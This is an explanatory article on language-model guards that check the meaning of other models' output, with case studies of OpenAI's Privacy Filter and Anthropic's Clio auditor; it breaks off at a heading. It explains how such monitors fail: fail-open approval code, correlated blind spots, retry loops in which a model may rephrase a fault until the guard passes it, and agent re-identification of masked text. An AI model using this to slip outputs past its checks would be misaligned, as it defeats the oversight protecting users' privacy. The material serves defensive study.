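# Language models as runtime guards on the meaning of other models' output

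## What a semantic postcondition is and how a model checks one

In software built on large language models, a guard is a component that inspects a model's output at run time and decides what happens to it before it reaches a person or another program. Some of the conditions a guard enforces concern the output's form. For example, the output may have to be valid JSON, a common format for structured data, and a few lines of ordinary code can test that. Other conditions concern meaning, such as that the output contains no personal data or that a summary is faithful to its source document. A semantic postcondition is a condition on meaning that an output must meet before release. Ordinary code cannot test such a condition reliably, so many systems give each output to a second language model and act on its verdict.

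The guarded model is the one whose output is checked, and a violation is an output that breaks the postcondition. A guard that is itself a model sometimes passes violations and sometimes flags acceptable text. The protection it gives depends on how often it makes each error and on whether it makes mistakes on the same texts as the guarded model.

### Contracts in ordinary programs

Postconditions come from work on proving programs correct. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and later writers call R the postcondition. Hoare's worked example is a routine that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Its postcondition is that the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r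 smaller than y. Hoare proves line by line, from axioms about arithmetic and assignment, that this holds whenever the routine finishes. The method assumes, as Hoare states at the outset, that everything a program will do follows in principle from its text.

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used such assertions to divide responsibility between the parts of a program. Under design by contract, the part that calls a routine must make the precondition true, and the routine must then make the postcondition true. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* gives the example of a routine that stores an item in a table. The caller must supply a non-empty key and a table with room in it. The routine must then leave the item in the table under that key, and the table must hold one more item than before. Each clause is a Boolean expression, which a computer can evaluate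 as true or false. A broken clause also shows where to look for the fault, because Meyer's *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992) attributes a violated precondition to a bug in the caller and a violated postcondition to a bug in the routine.

Eiffel programmers use these checks mainly to find bugs. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) describes how Eiffel turns contracts into runtime assertions during testing and removes them from the finalized program. This makes sense for a routine whose code determines its behaviour, because a bug removed during testing does not come back by itself.

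A call to a language model offers no such assurance. The reply varies from run to run, and the input can steer it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, conclude that the postcondition of such a call never holds by construction and holds only where the surrounding program checks it. The check therefore has to stay in the finished product and run on every output. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, built a software layer that checks preconditions and postconditions for each model call, including some about meaning. Whether a call fulfils its contract is random, so the developer estimates the probability by running the same call many times and counting how often every check passes.

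Of the conditions named at the start, the requirement that output be valid JSON is like one of Meyer's Boolean expressions. A parser accepts or rejects the text, returns the same result every time, and is wrong only if it has a bug.

Patterns can check only part of "no personal data". They can find an email address or a card number, but a sentence about the only dentist in a named village, who took leave in March for an operation, identifies the dentist without containing the dentist's name or a number. "Jordan" may be a person, a country or a river. Faithfulness is even harder to capture with a pattern because it is a relation between two texts. "The board approved the merger" is a faithful summary of minutes that record the approval, but not of minutes in which the board only discussed the merger. Code can check that the names and figures in a summary also occur in the source, but a summary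 can pass that check and still reverse who did what to whom.

### Where a model's verdict ranks as assurance

Weng and colleagues studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. For each place, one AI agent worked out from a functional description which constraints the call needed, without seeing the code, and another extracted the constraints that the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results in 17,428 separate judgments. The study sorts constraints by how strongly the program makes them hold:

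| Level of assurance | How the constraint holds | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt states it and nothing verifies it | Any error by the model, or text in its input that overrides the instruction |
| Code-checked | The program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | A bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | The component lacks the means to violate it, as when the model never receives a certain tool | Nothing |

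Weng and colleagues found that 72% of the postconditions that the calls needed were missing, incomplete or otherwise unmet, even though code checked 97% of those that the programs implemented. Code checked both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 5.3% of the sites satisfied their whole contract. They explain that most of these checks test form, such as whether a reply parses, while the contract also sets requirements on meaning. Better code closes part of the gap. The researchers wrote small patches for 38 weaknesses that they had triggered in running systems, and 23 of the patches closed the weakness completely. Some of the remaining 15 weaknesses needed a judgment of meaning that pattern matching cannot provide.

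A guard model can supply such a judgment, but it does not fit neatly into the table. The program tests the guard's verdict in code and rejects the output if the verdict is bad, which matches the definition of a code-checked constraint. However, code-checked constraints rank above prompt-only ones because only a bug can break them, and a guard model can be wrong without a bug. Inside the guard, the condition is again an instruction to a model or a behavior learned in training. The guard still improves on a prompt-only constraint because a violation now requires both the guarded model and the guard to fail. A model's verdict therefore belongs somewhere between prompt-only and code-checked, depending on its measured error rates. If the guard tends to fail in the same cases as the guarded model, its verdict ranks close to prompt-only.

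The code that acts on the verdict also needs a contract, because it can contain ordinary programming errors. Weng and colleagues found 72 model outputs, in 17 of the 40 systems, that classify or score something to decide what the program does next. STORM, a system that researches and writes long articles, asks a model whether each user's topic is appropriate, and treats any reply that doesn't begin with "No" as approval. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check in which a model decides whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The version in the study allowed the action if the reply was empty or did not parse, or if the request failed. Five of the six paths through that code ended in approval. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy check denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that carried out the click never read the denial.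 Measuring how well the guard model judges text would not reveal any of these failures.

### Kinds of guard, and what follows a failed check

Most of these checks use one of three kinds of model. A token classifier is usually a small model that labels each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) as belonging to some category, such as a person's name or an address, or to none. It marks specific passages instead of giving a single verdict on the whole text, so a program can cut those passages out. It is fast and takes little compute. It suits violations that sit in a particular stretch of text, but it is little help in checking faithfulness, where the fault may be something the summary leaves out.

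Developers make a fine-tuned guard model by training a language model further on labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, so that it can judge text against a fixed list of categories. Llama Guard, which Meta researchers introduced in 2023, is a well-known example. Changing the policy substantially usually requires new examples and more training.

A judge is a general-purpose model with the condition written into its prompt. The operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph, and can include the source document for the judge to compare with the summary. However, these checks can use many tokens. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that one yes-or-no check by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a step of an arithmetic task used 0.874 times as many tokens as producing the step.

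Older work on software contracts already covered what a program should do when a check fails. Eiffel Software recognises three sensible responses to a broken contract: try again with another strategy, stop in good order and report the failure to the caller, or, rarely, carry on because the alarm was false. Programs built on language models have similar options. They can block the output, which corresponds to the orderly stop, or retry by asking the guarded model for a new draft. If the guard has located the offending passage, they can redact it and release the rest. They can also escalate to a person, as the coding agent Cline does when it asks the user to approve an action.

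The right response to a violation depends on the condition. Redaction suits a stray telephone number but does little for a summary whose whole emphasis is wrong. Escalation needs a person with time to look, and in the systems that Weng and colleagues studied, 71% of model outputs went only to programs or to other models. Leoveanu-Condrei's layer retries, adding the error messages from earlier failures to the new prompt. If the attempts run out, the developer can have it return a safe default or the original output unchecked. Returning the unchecked output keeps the system running, but the postcondition then gives no protection in exactly the cases where the guard has reported a violation.

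### Error rates

A guard's miss rate and false alarm rate describe its performance on a given stream of text. The miss rate is the share of violations that the guard passes. Many studies instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the guard flags. From day to day, an operator instead sees precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the guard.

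If a guard with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3% checks 10,000 outputs, 200 of which are violations, it flags 180 of the violations and passes 20. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs, so 180 of its 474 alarms, or 38%, are correct. If the program blocks whatever the guard flags, the share of violations in what it releases falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but it also blocks the 294 acceptable outputs. If it sends alarms to a person instead, that person finds nothing wrong in most of them. With 20 violations in 10,000 outputs instead of 200, only about 6% of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

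The miss rate in that calculation usually comes from a test set, and the violations in a test set are often ones that researchers wrote or planted. The violations that matter in use are those that the guarded model produces by itself. These may be harder to spot, because a model that writes a plausible error writes it plausibly for other models too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight judge models. Suppose, then, that the guard misses 40% of this particular model's own errors:

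| Of 10,000 outputs, 200 of them violations | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations passed | 20 | 80 |
| Violations flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 294 | 294 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 38% | 29% |
| Violations among released outputs, if the program blocks | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Four times as many violations get through, but the day-to-day record shows little sign of it. The operator sees 414 alarms instead of 474, which could equally mean that the guarded model has improved. The operator can detect the difference only by checking a sample of the outputs that passed. Adding a second guard does not reliably fix this, because the miss rates of two guards multiply only if their errors are independent.

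All these rates also require a correct answer to compare with. JSON checks have one, but for personal data and faithfulness it usually comes from human labellers, who disagree about borderline cases. Part of any measured error rate for those checks therefore reflects how the labellers decided such cases.

### Retrying until a draft passes

Retrying after an alarm looks like the most attractive response because the user gets an answer in the end, but it also gives violations more chances to get past the guard. Suppose half of the guarded model's drafts for a hard request are violations, and the guard misses 40% of violations and raises false alarms on 3% of good drafts. Out of 100 drafts, the guard passes 20 of the 50 violations and 48.5 of the 50 good ones. If the program keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, 20 out of every 68.5 answers it delivers for this request, or 29%, are violations.

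Zhao and colleagues prove the general formula. If ε is the share of drafts that are violations, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of violations among delivered outputs is

εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − f))

and the average number of drafts per delivery is one divided by the denominator, here about 1.46. Putting the earlier 2% of violations into the same formula gives 0.8%, the figure in the table above. The same guard thus lets through a violation in about one delivery in 120 on ordinary requests and in nearly one in three on hard ones, and an average over all requests hides the hard ones.

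Blocking without a retry gives the same 29% among delivered outputs, but fewer deliveries. Iyengar derives how the outcome changes with the number of drafts that the program allows itself, and for this request the formula gives:

| Drafts allowed | Good output delivered | Violation delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (block after one failure) | 48.5% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 26.3% | 9.9% |
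| 3 | 68.6% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| No limit | 70.8% | 29.2% | 0% |

Further attempts turn refusals into answers, and 29% of those answers are violations. Good deliveries level off at 71%, the share of passing drafts that are good, however many drafts the program requests. If a violation does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a good answer does good, it is better to deliver nothing for this request than to deliver whatever passes.

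*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) already showed that drawing more samples cannot lower the probability that a checker accepts a wrong one. The paper studied programming problems, using a benchmark's basic unit tests as the checker and a larger hidden set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. It then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the checker. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was finite and often below ten, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

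*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern on coding tasks. Two small models, Ornith and Gemma, worked on 72 tasks, and a program gave them further attempts until their code passed a set of public tests. Stricter final tests then failed 25 of the 69 Ornith programs that had passed, and 11 of Gemma's 62. Ornith's programs failed the final tests more often when they had passed the public tests on a retry (8 of 15) than on the first attempt (17 of 54). Gemma's did not (2 of 13 on a retry, 9 of 49 on the first attempt), and the numbers are small. The checkers in both of these studies are unit tests, which are ordinary code, so the results show how an incomplete check affects a retry loop, but not how often a language model misjudges meaning.

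Real loops also depart from the formula's assumptions that successive drafts are independent and that the guard's error rates are the same for every draft. A loop that feeds error messages back, as Leoveanu-Condrei's does, deliberately makes each new draft depend on earlier ones. The guarded model may respond by removing the fault or by rephrasing it until the guard no longer flags it, and a log of passed drafts looks the same in both cases.

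Checking each draft more than once helps only under a similar assumption. If two checks of the same draft erred independently, requiring both to pass would cut the 29% to about 15%. Iyengar models the opposite extreme, in which a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, so a second check changes nothing. Real judges fall between these extremes. In Iyengar's data, a majority vote over more judge calls lowered the attainable precision on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

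### What no guard can guarantee

A better guard lowers these error rates, but only some policies allow a perfect guard, one that stops everything the policy forbids and lets everything else through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can emit any finite string of text, a perfect guard is possible exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, an algorithm can decide whether any string is forbidden by searching for a prompt that could have produced it and then running the guard on the prompt and string together. The theorem also applies to guards that are language models, because they too are computations.

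For a policy that no algorithm can decide, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. A guard can still block every forbidden output, most simply by blocking everything, but it will then also block infinitely many permitted ones. An algorithm can enforce a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether it is false, or for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action when run. The theorem can't be applied to "no personal data" or "faithful to the source" until someone specifies exactly which strings each policy forbids, and nobody has.

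Amer and colleagues caution that the theorem implies little in practice. Any model with a limit on the length of its output can emit only finitely many strings, and a perfect guard for a finite set exists in principle, though no general method will construct it. More important, the theorem establishes that a guard gets infinitely many strings wrong, but it gives no lower bound on average error. No model may ever write most of those strings. For any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks a permitted output as rarely as one likes, but the proof does not show how to build it for a given policy.

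A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to get a violation past the guard, because that person chooses outputs on which the guard fails. If attackers make one request in a thousand and succeed half the time, the expected loss per request is at least one two-thousandth of the harm of a single success, however rarely the guard errs on everyone else's text. When the goal is to prevent an action rather than a text, exact enforcement may be possible by other means. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, perfectly enforces a ban on a specified list of actions. For rules about what a text means, Amer and colleagues recommend writing down the error rate that the operator will tolerate and the kinds of use and adversary for which it must hold.

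## Finding personal data: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free token classifier that finds and masks personal data in text. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them on any one token, so it can run on a laptop. Users therefore don't have to send unmasked text to another company's server.

### From text generator to classifier

According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI built the filter from a small generative language model similar in design to gpt-oss, a pair of models it had published earlier. A generative model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. OpenAI replaced the model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, with one that scores 33 possible labels for each token of the input. It also removed the restriction that each position can use only earlier text,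 since the words after a number often show what the number is. OpenAI then trained the model on texts in which every token had a label. The resulting classifier labels a whole text in one pass instead of writing an answer token by token.

The labels cover eight categories: people's names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most definitions require a link to a private person, so a company's public switchboard number should stay in the text. Each category has four labels. Three mark the beginning, inside and end of a passage, and the fourth marks a passage of a single token. A background label for everything else brings the total to 33. The model card gives the example "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word counts as one token, "Ben" is the beginning of a name and "Morgan" its end, "lives at" is background,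 and "12", "3rd" and "St." are the beginning, inside and end of an address.

The model finds much more personal data when nearby words show what it is. In OpenAI's test on short English examples, it found 86% of personal items when those words came before the item, 71% when they came after, and 58% when the item stood alone. For phone numbers, the figures were 92%, 57% and 32%.

Privacy Filter is worse at using clues that are far from the personal data. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time, but in each of its eight layers a token can draw only on the 128 tokens to either side, so a clue more than 1,024 tokens away cannot affect that token's scores. OpenAI tested the model on texts that introduce a code word for an account number and give the number later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI attributes this to a shortage of such examples in training, but more examples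 would not remove the 1,024-token limit, which comes from the architecture.

### How the decoder trades misses against false alarms

Privacy Filter chooses labels with a Viterbi decoder, an algorithm that finds the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score. In a valid sequence, every span that begins also ends. Taking the highest-scoring label for each token separately could mark the beginning of a name but not its end. At each token, the decoder keeps only the best sequence so far for each possible last label, so it never has to list every combination.

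Developers can adjust the decoder with six numbers called biases. Each applies to one kind of step between tokens: staying in the background, entering a span, continuing it, closing it, returning to the background, or starting a new span immediately after another. According to Software Mansion's *Interface*, a documentation page for app developers, the decoder adds the bias to a sequence's score each time that step occurs. A positive bias makes the step more likely, and at the default of zero the decoder only enforces validity.

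Take the sentence "Visit Jordan Hill today", in which Jordan Hill may be a friend or a suburb, and suppose that "Visit" and "today" are certainly background. With invented numbers, the classifier might give "Jordan" a probability of 0.45 of beginning a name, 0.40 of being background and 0.15 of being a one-word name. It might give "Hill" 0.55 for background, 0.40 for the end of a name and 0.05 for a one-word name. Taken separately, the likeliest labels are the beginning of a name and then background, which is not a valid sequence. The decoder multiplies the probabilities along each valid sequence (in practice it adds their logarithms):

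| Reading of "Jordan Hill" | All biases zero | Bias of 0.5 for entering a span |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.220 | 0.220 |
| One name, "Jordan Hill" | 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.180 | 0.297 |
| "Jordan" is a name, "Hill" is not | 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.083 | 0.136 |

The other two valid readings score below 0.04 in both columns. With all biases at zero, the first reading scores highest and the program leaves the sentence unchanged. A bias of 0.5 for entering a span multiplies the scores of the other readings by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the program now masks both words. This prevents a miss if Jordan Hill is a friend, but causes a false alarm if it is a suburb. The bias applies equally to every sentence and doesn't help the program tell a friend from a suburb, so an operator who uses it to lower the miss rate has to accept more false alarms.

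OpenAI's own example appears to contain a false alarm. The release announcement shows a business email before and after masking. The filter masks the sender's name and phone number, but also a product's launch date, although the definition of a private date covers only dates that identify a private person.

### Why one test gives 96% and another 51%

OpenAI's headline result comes from PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six European languages (PII stands for personally identifiable information). On its test portion, Privacy Filter had a token-level precision P of 94.0% and recall R of 98.0%. Researchers usually combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean 2PR/(P + R), which here is 96.0%. Scored on whole spans instead of tokens, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 92.6%.

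OpenAI also reports an F1 of 97.4% on corrected labels. When its staff reviewed the filter's apparent errors, many turned out to be errors in the dataset. OpenAI then had GPT-5.4, one of its general-purpose models, review the spans that Privacy Filter had flagged and the dataset had not. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data, and human reviewers who checked 100 spans agreed with it every time. On labelled spans that the filter had missed, GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI left those labels unchanged. Because the corrections covered only apparent false positives, precision rose to 96.8% while recall barely changed.

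A recall of 98% also offers less protection than it seems to, because the postcondition applies to the whole text. If a filter had a 98% chance of finding each personal item, independently of the others, then 18% of texts with ten such items would still contain at least one after masking. Real misses probably cluster, so they would affect fewer texts.

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with a much wider range of material. Its synthetic records include emails, chats, support tickets and log entries in 25 languages and nine scripts, and its 51 types of personal data include religion, medical information and job titles. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 per language. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are general-purpose models that worked from a prompt, and both have since been superseded. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, relies mostly on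 rules but also uses a small model to recognise names. GLiNER is a small model that looks for whatever types of data its user lists.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | F1 averaged over the 51 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |

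The first column is the main score, which counts a detection as correct if it overlaps a labelled span of the same type. No test isolates why Privacy Filter scores 0.512 here and 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, but the available figures give some idea of how much each difference matters.

The main score accepts any overlap, which is more lenient than requiring whole spans to match, so the matching rule can't explain why that score is low. Requiring an exact match does help to explain why the exact-span score is much lower. REDACT labels a full name as a whole and also labels the given name and family name separately. Privacy Filter puts a single span around "Ben Morgan", which can exactly match only one of those three labels.

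Language probably accounts for a modest part of the gap. OpenAI tested the filter on synthetic text in 13 other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, in roughly the format of PII-Masking-300k. F1 was at least 0.85 in all of them except Hausa, where it was 0.76. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found far worse results for people's names in encyclopedic text, with an F1 of 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, but the English score was also low, at 0.40. Many people in encyclopedic text are presumably public figures, whose names the filter is supposed to leave in place.

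The label set probably matters most. Privacy Filter has no category for religion, health or job titles, so it misses most such items by design. When all 51 types are weighted equally, its score falls from 0.512 to 0.254, while GPT-4.1, which can look for any type its prompt describes, loses only 0.03. REDACT also counts placeholders such as "[NAME]" as items to find, but OpenAI's definitions exclude them.

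Results on another dataset, SPY, show how much labelling policy can affect a score. SPY consists of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, and it labels only the personal data of the person asking, so masking anyone else's name counts as a false alarm. Uppala measured an exact-span F1 of 0.46 on the medical part, against 0.86 on 2,000 examples from PII-Masking-300k. Almost all of the drop came from false alarms, with precision at 32% against 86%, while recall hardly differed (82% against 85%). OpenAI reported a token-level F1 of 0.545 on SPY, which rose to 0.962 after further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples.

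### Sensitive, shortened and masked mentions

Vats and colleagues also sort personal data into three tiers of sensitivity. The high tier includes religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. The middle tier includes names and contact details, and the low tier includes cities and job titles. Recall on the high tier was 0.07 for Presidio, 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude. Presidio's recall was higher on the low tier, at 0.23, while the other four had their highest recall on the high tier.

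Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 overstates how well it finds personal data. According to Vats and colleagues, much of that recall comes from its broad labels for identity and account numbers, and it still has trouble with categories such as religion. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude may also be somewhat high, because synthetic text tends to state a person's religion or illness in distinctive words.

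The detectors differed more on shortened mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions but only 2% of partial ones, while GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude 84%. Both language models did worse on mentions that the text had already masked, and Presidio found 7% of those, but missing a placeholder discloses little. In a much smaller test by OpenAI, Privacy Filter found 96% of 24 shortened names. Its recall ranged from 63% to 98% across the nine kinds of unusual formatting that OpenAI tried.

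Any miss rate for "sensitive" data depends on the sensitivity tiers, which are open to dispute. Two annotators checked the labels of 510 items in REDACT. They accepted 99% of the type labels, but on sensitivity they agreed with each other 90.5% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of only 0.25. This statistic measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, since (0.905 − 0.873)/(1 − 0.873) is 0.25. That would fit both annotators accepting nearly every label but seldom objecting to the same ones.

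### Training labels from a GPT-5 model

OpenAI used a model from the GPT-5 family to label some of the unlabelled public texts on which it trained Privacy Filter. A guard trained this way could acquire the labelling model's blind spots. If the labelling model tended to overlook a certain kind of regional name, for example, Privacy Filter would learn to overlook it too. If the filter then guarded another GPT-5 model, that model might leave such a name in a summary because it did not treat the name as personal, and the filter would pass it. The filter's miss rate would then be higher on the guarded model's own errors than on a test set.

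This is possible but has not been measured. Other training data could have corrected such a blind spot, including synthetic examples in which OpenAI inserted the personal data itself and so knew where it was. The tests by OpenAI, Uppala, and Vats and colleagues do not compare the filter's misses with those of a GPT-5 model. The corrected version of PII-Masking-300k would not reveal a shared blind spot either, because GPT-5.4 added labels only where Privacy Filter had already flagged something. An item that both the original labels and the filter missed still counts as correctly passed.

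### Text that identifies someone without a name

All of these scores treat personal data as a set of passages to find, so they don't cover cases like the village dentist in the previous section, where ordinary details identify someone in combination. Suppose a text describes a 43-year-old woman who works as a vet in a town of 20,000 people. If half the residents are women, one in 80 is 43, one in 500 is a vet, and these traits are independent, the expected number of residents who fit the description is 0.25, so anyone who does fit is probably the only one. Deleting her occupation would leave about 125 candidates and deleting her age about 20, but deleting her sex would hardly help. A filter that judges each passage separately does not account for how these details combine.

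In *RAT-Bench* (2026), Krčo, Yao and colleagues criticise recall because it counts every removed detail equally. European data protection law instead treats data as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues point out in *CAPID* (2026) that PII-Masking-300k labels only direct identifiers, such as names and contact details, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a filter meets this standard.

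RAT-Bench measures the risk of identification directly. A language model reads the masked text and tries to recover facts about the person. The person counts as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, or enough other facts to narrow the population to fewer than about five people. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Privacy Filter using Malaysian population data. For each setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 100 transcripts about synthetic people whose details made them easy to single out, then tried to re-identify them from the masked text. The table gives the share it re-identified in Malaysian English. The last column gives the results when a smaller Claude model masked the text using a published prompt called Rescriber.

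| What the transcript contains | No masking | Privacy Filter | Presidio | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers in standard form | 100% | 18% | 40% | 21% |
| Identifiers in non-standard form | 91% | 59% | 50% | 31% |
| Indirect clues only | 35% | 18% | 2% | 1% |

Privacy Filter did best on identifiers in standard form and worst on the other two kinds of transcript. When the transcripts held only indirect clues, Claude Sonnet re-identified 18% of the people after Privacy Filter had masked the text, but only 2% after Presidio, which had by far the lowest score in REDACT. This is probably because Presidio masks places and dates in general, while OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to keep context that has no close link to a person. Privacy Filter also altered these transcripts less than the other two detectors did. The percentages do not estimate the risk in ordinary text, because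 Chew and colleagues chose people who were easy to single out and rewrote 61 of the 100 transcripts in the last row to strengthen the clues.

Identification becomes easier when the model can search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, started with 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. GPT-5.4-mini used public facts about each person to write an invented interview with them about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed all personal names and other directly identifying details, such as the name of a company the interviewee had founded. They then instructed 15 model configurations, most of them with web search, to identify the interviewees. The five best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models without search did so in 15% to 28%.

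Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the interviewee. Masking with Presidio lowered the mean accuracy of 12 configurations from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one of them still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the identifying information was mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period. Wen and Li also trained a small model on records of earlier identifications to find such phrases. Redacting the phrases it found lowered mean accuracy to 35.1% and changed 2.64% of the characters.

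The interviewees in AgentDoxx had published a lot about themselves, so these rates do not apply to the general public. Wen and Li did not test Privacy Filter, but it has no category for roles or projects either. Checking for this kind of disclosure requires a guard that evaluates the whole text, as the privacy auditor in Anthropic's Clio does with summaries of conversations.

OpenAI's April model card describes Privacy Filter as an aid and "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". The abstract of the August edition, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), repeats the warning. One potential misuse listed in both editions is treating text as safe to release because the filter left it unredacted, which is what a program does if Privacy Filter is its only guard. OpenAI recommends also keeping human review for medical, legal, financial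 and similarly sensitive work.

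## Checking summaries of private conversations: Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use its Claude models for without having staff read their conversations. Claude summarizes each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, and Claude writes a short name and a two-sentence description for each cluster (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Analysts see the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster, but not the conversations themselves.

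The postcondition is that no description reveals private information about users. Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person or that points to a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. A span detector such as Privacy Filter is not enough to check this condition.

### The four privacy layers

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. The first layer is an instruction in its prompt to leave out personal identifiers and all proper nouns.

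The second layer is ordinary code. After clustering, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum removes clusters filled by a single user. Because this layer only counts, it can't misjudge meaning, but it also can't stop a detail from one conversation from appearing in the description of a cluster of a hundred.

In the third layer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, writes the cluster's name and description. It uses 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the description shows how the cluster differs. Anthropic again instructs the model to omit private information, but the published prompt also includes an instruction to be as descriptive as possible, and the details that best distinguish a group may also identify it.

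The fourth layer is the privacy auditor. A separate call to the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads each cluster's name and description and rates the cluster from 1 to 5. Clio removes clusters rated below 3. The auditor therefore acts as a guard on the Claude call that wrote the description.

| Rating | Meaning | Example from Tamkin and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies an individual or a very small group | A request for help with a résumé that includes personal details | Removed |
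| 2 | Identifies a specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up | Removed |
| 3 | Narrows identification to a few thousand people | An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio | Kept |
| 4 | Identifies someone only with much additional context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop | Kept |
| 5 | Contains no identifying detail | An analogy for two data types in Python | Kept |

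The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. In the auditor's prompt, an example summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because it could be about anyone. A summary about a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town gets a 2.

Anthropic applies all four layers only when it uses Clio for research. For safety investigations, it switches off the size thresholds and the auditor so a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts involved.

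### How Anthropic tested the auditor

Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster descriptions, of which 607 were acceptable and 630 were not. The acceptable ones came from a real run of Clio. To make the others, models and human annotators inserted invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into acceptable descriptions. The auditor put 98% of the descriptions on the correct side of the threshold.

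That accuracy corresponds to about 25 mistakes, which the paper does not divide into misses and false alarms. The miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if all were false alarms, to 4%, if all were misses. The division matters more than the total because a miss exposes somebody's information, while a false alarm loses Anthropic one cluster of results.

The violations in this test were also planted, and may be easier to catch than the ones Clio itself produces. An invented street address stands out in a description of cooking questions, unlike a detail that Claude did not recognise as identifying when it wrote the description.

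Tamkin and colleagues then used the auditor to measure how much private content remained at three points in a run over 5,000 conversations:

| Text rated by the auditor | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Cluster descriptions | None |

Almost all the cluster descriptions received a 5, a few received a 4, and none received a 3 or lower. The first layer therefore removed most of what the auditor could recognise as private, and clustering and rewriting removed the rest, so the fourth layer had nothing to remove. The run is evidence that the earlier layers work, but it doesn't show that the auditor can catch a leak they miss.

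### What a count of zero supports

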